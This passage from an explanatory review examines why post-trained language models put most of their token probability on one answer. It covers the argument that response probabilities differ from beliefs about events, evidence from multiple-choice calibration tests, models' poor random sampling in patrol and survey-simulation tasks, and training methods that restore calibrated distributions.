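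The same paper reports that instruction tuning slightly helped three small models, which would conflict with the OLMo 2 result, but for two of them the reported change seems to have the wrong sign. By the paper's scores for each type of task, Qwen3.5 2B passed about 17% of the relevant tasks before tuning and 13% after, and Llama 3.2 1B passed about 11% before and 7% after.

### Three things a token probability can mean

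In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, first posted in 2025, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that researchers expect the wrong thing of token probabilities. A token probability can describe how a text is likely to continue, which response is best, or how likely an event is. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time but writers mention heads more often than that, the probability that a text says "heads" is above 60%, while the probability of the event is 60%.

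| What the probability describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| How text about this coin continues | 75%, if that is how often writers say heads |
| The best guess about a toss nobody has seen | 100% |
| The coin itself | 60% |

Certainty is the better strategy here for the same reason as under a right-or-wrong reward. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while a model that guesses heads 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time.

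Wagner and Abend formalize this with an agent that has a belief about the event and a rule $f$ for turning the belief into an answer. The probability that it writes answer $y$ is

$$p(y) = \sum_f p(f)\,\Pr\bigl(f(\text{belief}) = y\bigr).$$

Suppose an agent correctly believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If it names the more likely side 80% of the time and otherwise samples from its belief, it writes "heads" with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is 32 percentage points above the true chance. The token probability is guaranteed to match the true chance only if the agent's belief is correct and it always samples from that belief, which would make its answers less accurate than always naming the more likely side.

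On this view, preference training and right-or-wrong rewards turn a model of text into a model that picks responses, and the exponential reweighting in RLHF and DPO is one way to do this. Wagner and Abend call the usual diagnosis of overconfidence "a category error", because nobody should have expected response probabilities to equal the chance of being right. They recommend asking the model to write the probability in its output, which removes the conflict because the accurate reply to "how likely is heads?" is 60%.

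### A peak in the wrong place

Under this argument, sharpening can be reasonable only if the peak is on the best answer. Someone betting on the marbles should name the more numerous colour. In its first answer, Mixtral put nearly all its probability on purple, although only 51 of the 149 marbles were purple, so a bet on that answer would have been right about a third of the time. Errors that depend on word order or on the name of a colour are failures under all three readings.

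The argument also doesn't excuse overconfident stated numbers. Post-training also made stated percentages less well calibrated in the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, and a model that states 95% when it is right 60% of the time gives a bad answer to a question about probability. Wagner and Abend accept that models' stated probabilities are often poor, but consider this a shortcoming of current models that ordinary post-training can fix. RLCR's results give that view some support.

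Their case also depends on the model drawing its answer at random. A program that reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the highest gets the same accuracy whether the top option has 60% or 100%. So for short answers, a developer can have both calibrated probabilities and the best guess. Slocum and colleagues did nearly this when they flattened a DPO model's probabilities and found better calibration at similar accuracy. Long replies are harder, because the program would have to sample many replies and group them by meaning to find the most likely answer.

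### What multiple-choice tests still show

The most common evidence that post-training harms calibration is a higher ECE on multiple-choice questions, which is also the evidence most vulnerable to this criticism. A model that always puts all its probability on its best answer will look overconfident unless it is always right, even if it can estimate its chances well. The same applies to sampled confidence, and even to P(True), since the best reply to "is this answer right?" is "True" whenever the chance is above one half. So a rise in ECE from 0.06 to 0.22 doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse at estimating its chance of being right.

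Post-training did remove something useful. Before it, GPT-4's letter probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly, and Wagner and Abend's own analysis suggests why. They accept that token probabilities match the chances of events when the text faithfully reports outcomes. Exam questions printed with their answers come close to this, because the letter after the question is usually the right answer rather than somebody's guess. It is therefore reasonable to read a base model's letter probabilities as beliefs.

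Wagner and Abend expect a prompt that contains solved examples to push even a base model towards picking the best response. But the base models tested by Kadavath and colleagues and by He and colleagues were well calibrated with such prompts, which is evidence against this. So the criticism is strongest against the inference that a post-trained model must believe its answers too strongly if it puts most of its probability on one answer letter. It is much weaker against the finding that post-training destroyed a working measure of confidence.

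### When the user wants the distribution itself

For some requests, the best response is a random choice. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the model's habits will strike the server it inspects least. If the patrol chooses evenly, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. Against three Gemini models, over 1,024 independent choices each, the attacker would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Here a peaked distribution is a defect even if the only goal is to give the best response.

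The same team found that Gemini models asked to write a quiz usually put the right answer at C. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports the same kind of bias in quizzes and finds that models writing descriptions of people also miss the demographic targets they are given.

Simulated surveys raise the problem on a larger scale. Some researchers use language models in place of human respondents, giving the model a different persona for each call and adding up the answers. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. When they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. The total variation distance between the combined answers and the real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of responses cut this to 0.22.

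That result supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask for probabilities in words. The gap was wider on artificial targets, 0.03 against 0.52, but there the prompt had stated the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. The survey result is better evidence that a model can retain knowledge of a distribution it can't sample from, though a distance of 0.22 is still a large error.

Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. On some targets, the gap between GPT-4o's top two logits was more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

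For a die or a patrol, the model can state the probabilities and a program can make the draw. This is harder for a request such as "tell me a random city", where nobody can list all the valid answers, or for a simulation that needs a separate reply from each person. Jang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which made the replies more varied and reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36.

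In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 post-trained models to produce random numbers from 24 families of distributions. Sampling error fell by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 families left out of the training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests for random names or cities, but some models became worse at arithmetic. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes another training method meant to preserve a spread of possible answers. Models trained this way had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons with base and instruction-tuned versions.

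A spread of answers is not always welcome, however. Wagner and Abend consider a model that copies public opinion on the shape of the Earth. If a tenth of people think it is flat, a tenth of users would receive a confident false answer. A researcher simulating a poll needs that spread, but a user asking for a fact needs the best answer. No single degree of sharpness suits both uses, so the model has to infer from the request which kind of answer to give.

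### Systems that act on confidence

Many systems use a model's confidence to make decisions, such as whether to search for documents, call a larger model or pass the case to a person. That confidence needs to be calibrated, but it doesn't have to be the probability of the answer's tokens. Wagner and Abend would have the model write its confidence in the reply. This adds text to every reply, and current models tend to use only a few round numbers. Token probabilities are finer-grained and need no extra text, so developers would like to keep them calibrated.

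In longer replies, token probabilities also reflect things unrelated to correctness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that models are more certain of the later pieces of a word than of its first piece, so the mix of words and symbols in a reply can change its average certainty.

Decision models avoid the conflict by separating probabilities from choices. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines models that return a probability for every option on a fixed list. Their developers train them for calibration, in one case with proper scoring rules. The surrounding program can then take the most likely option, draw at random or ask a person, so the model is not penalised for reporting 60%.

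A conversational model has to choose its own words, so it can't leave the choice to a program in this way. It could still be behaviorally calibrated in the sense of Kalai and colleagues, even if every answer and every "I don't know" had a token probability close to 1. This model would score as badly overconfident on a test of letter probabilities, but its decisions about when to answer would be sound.
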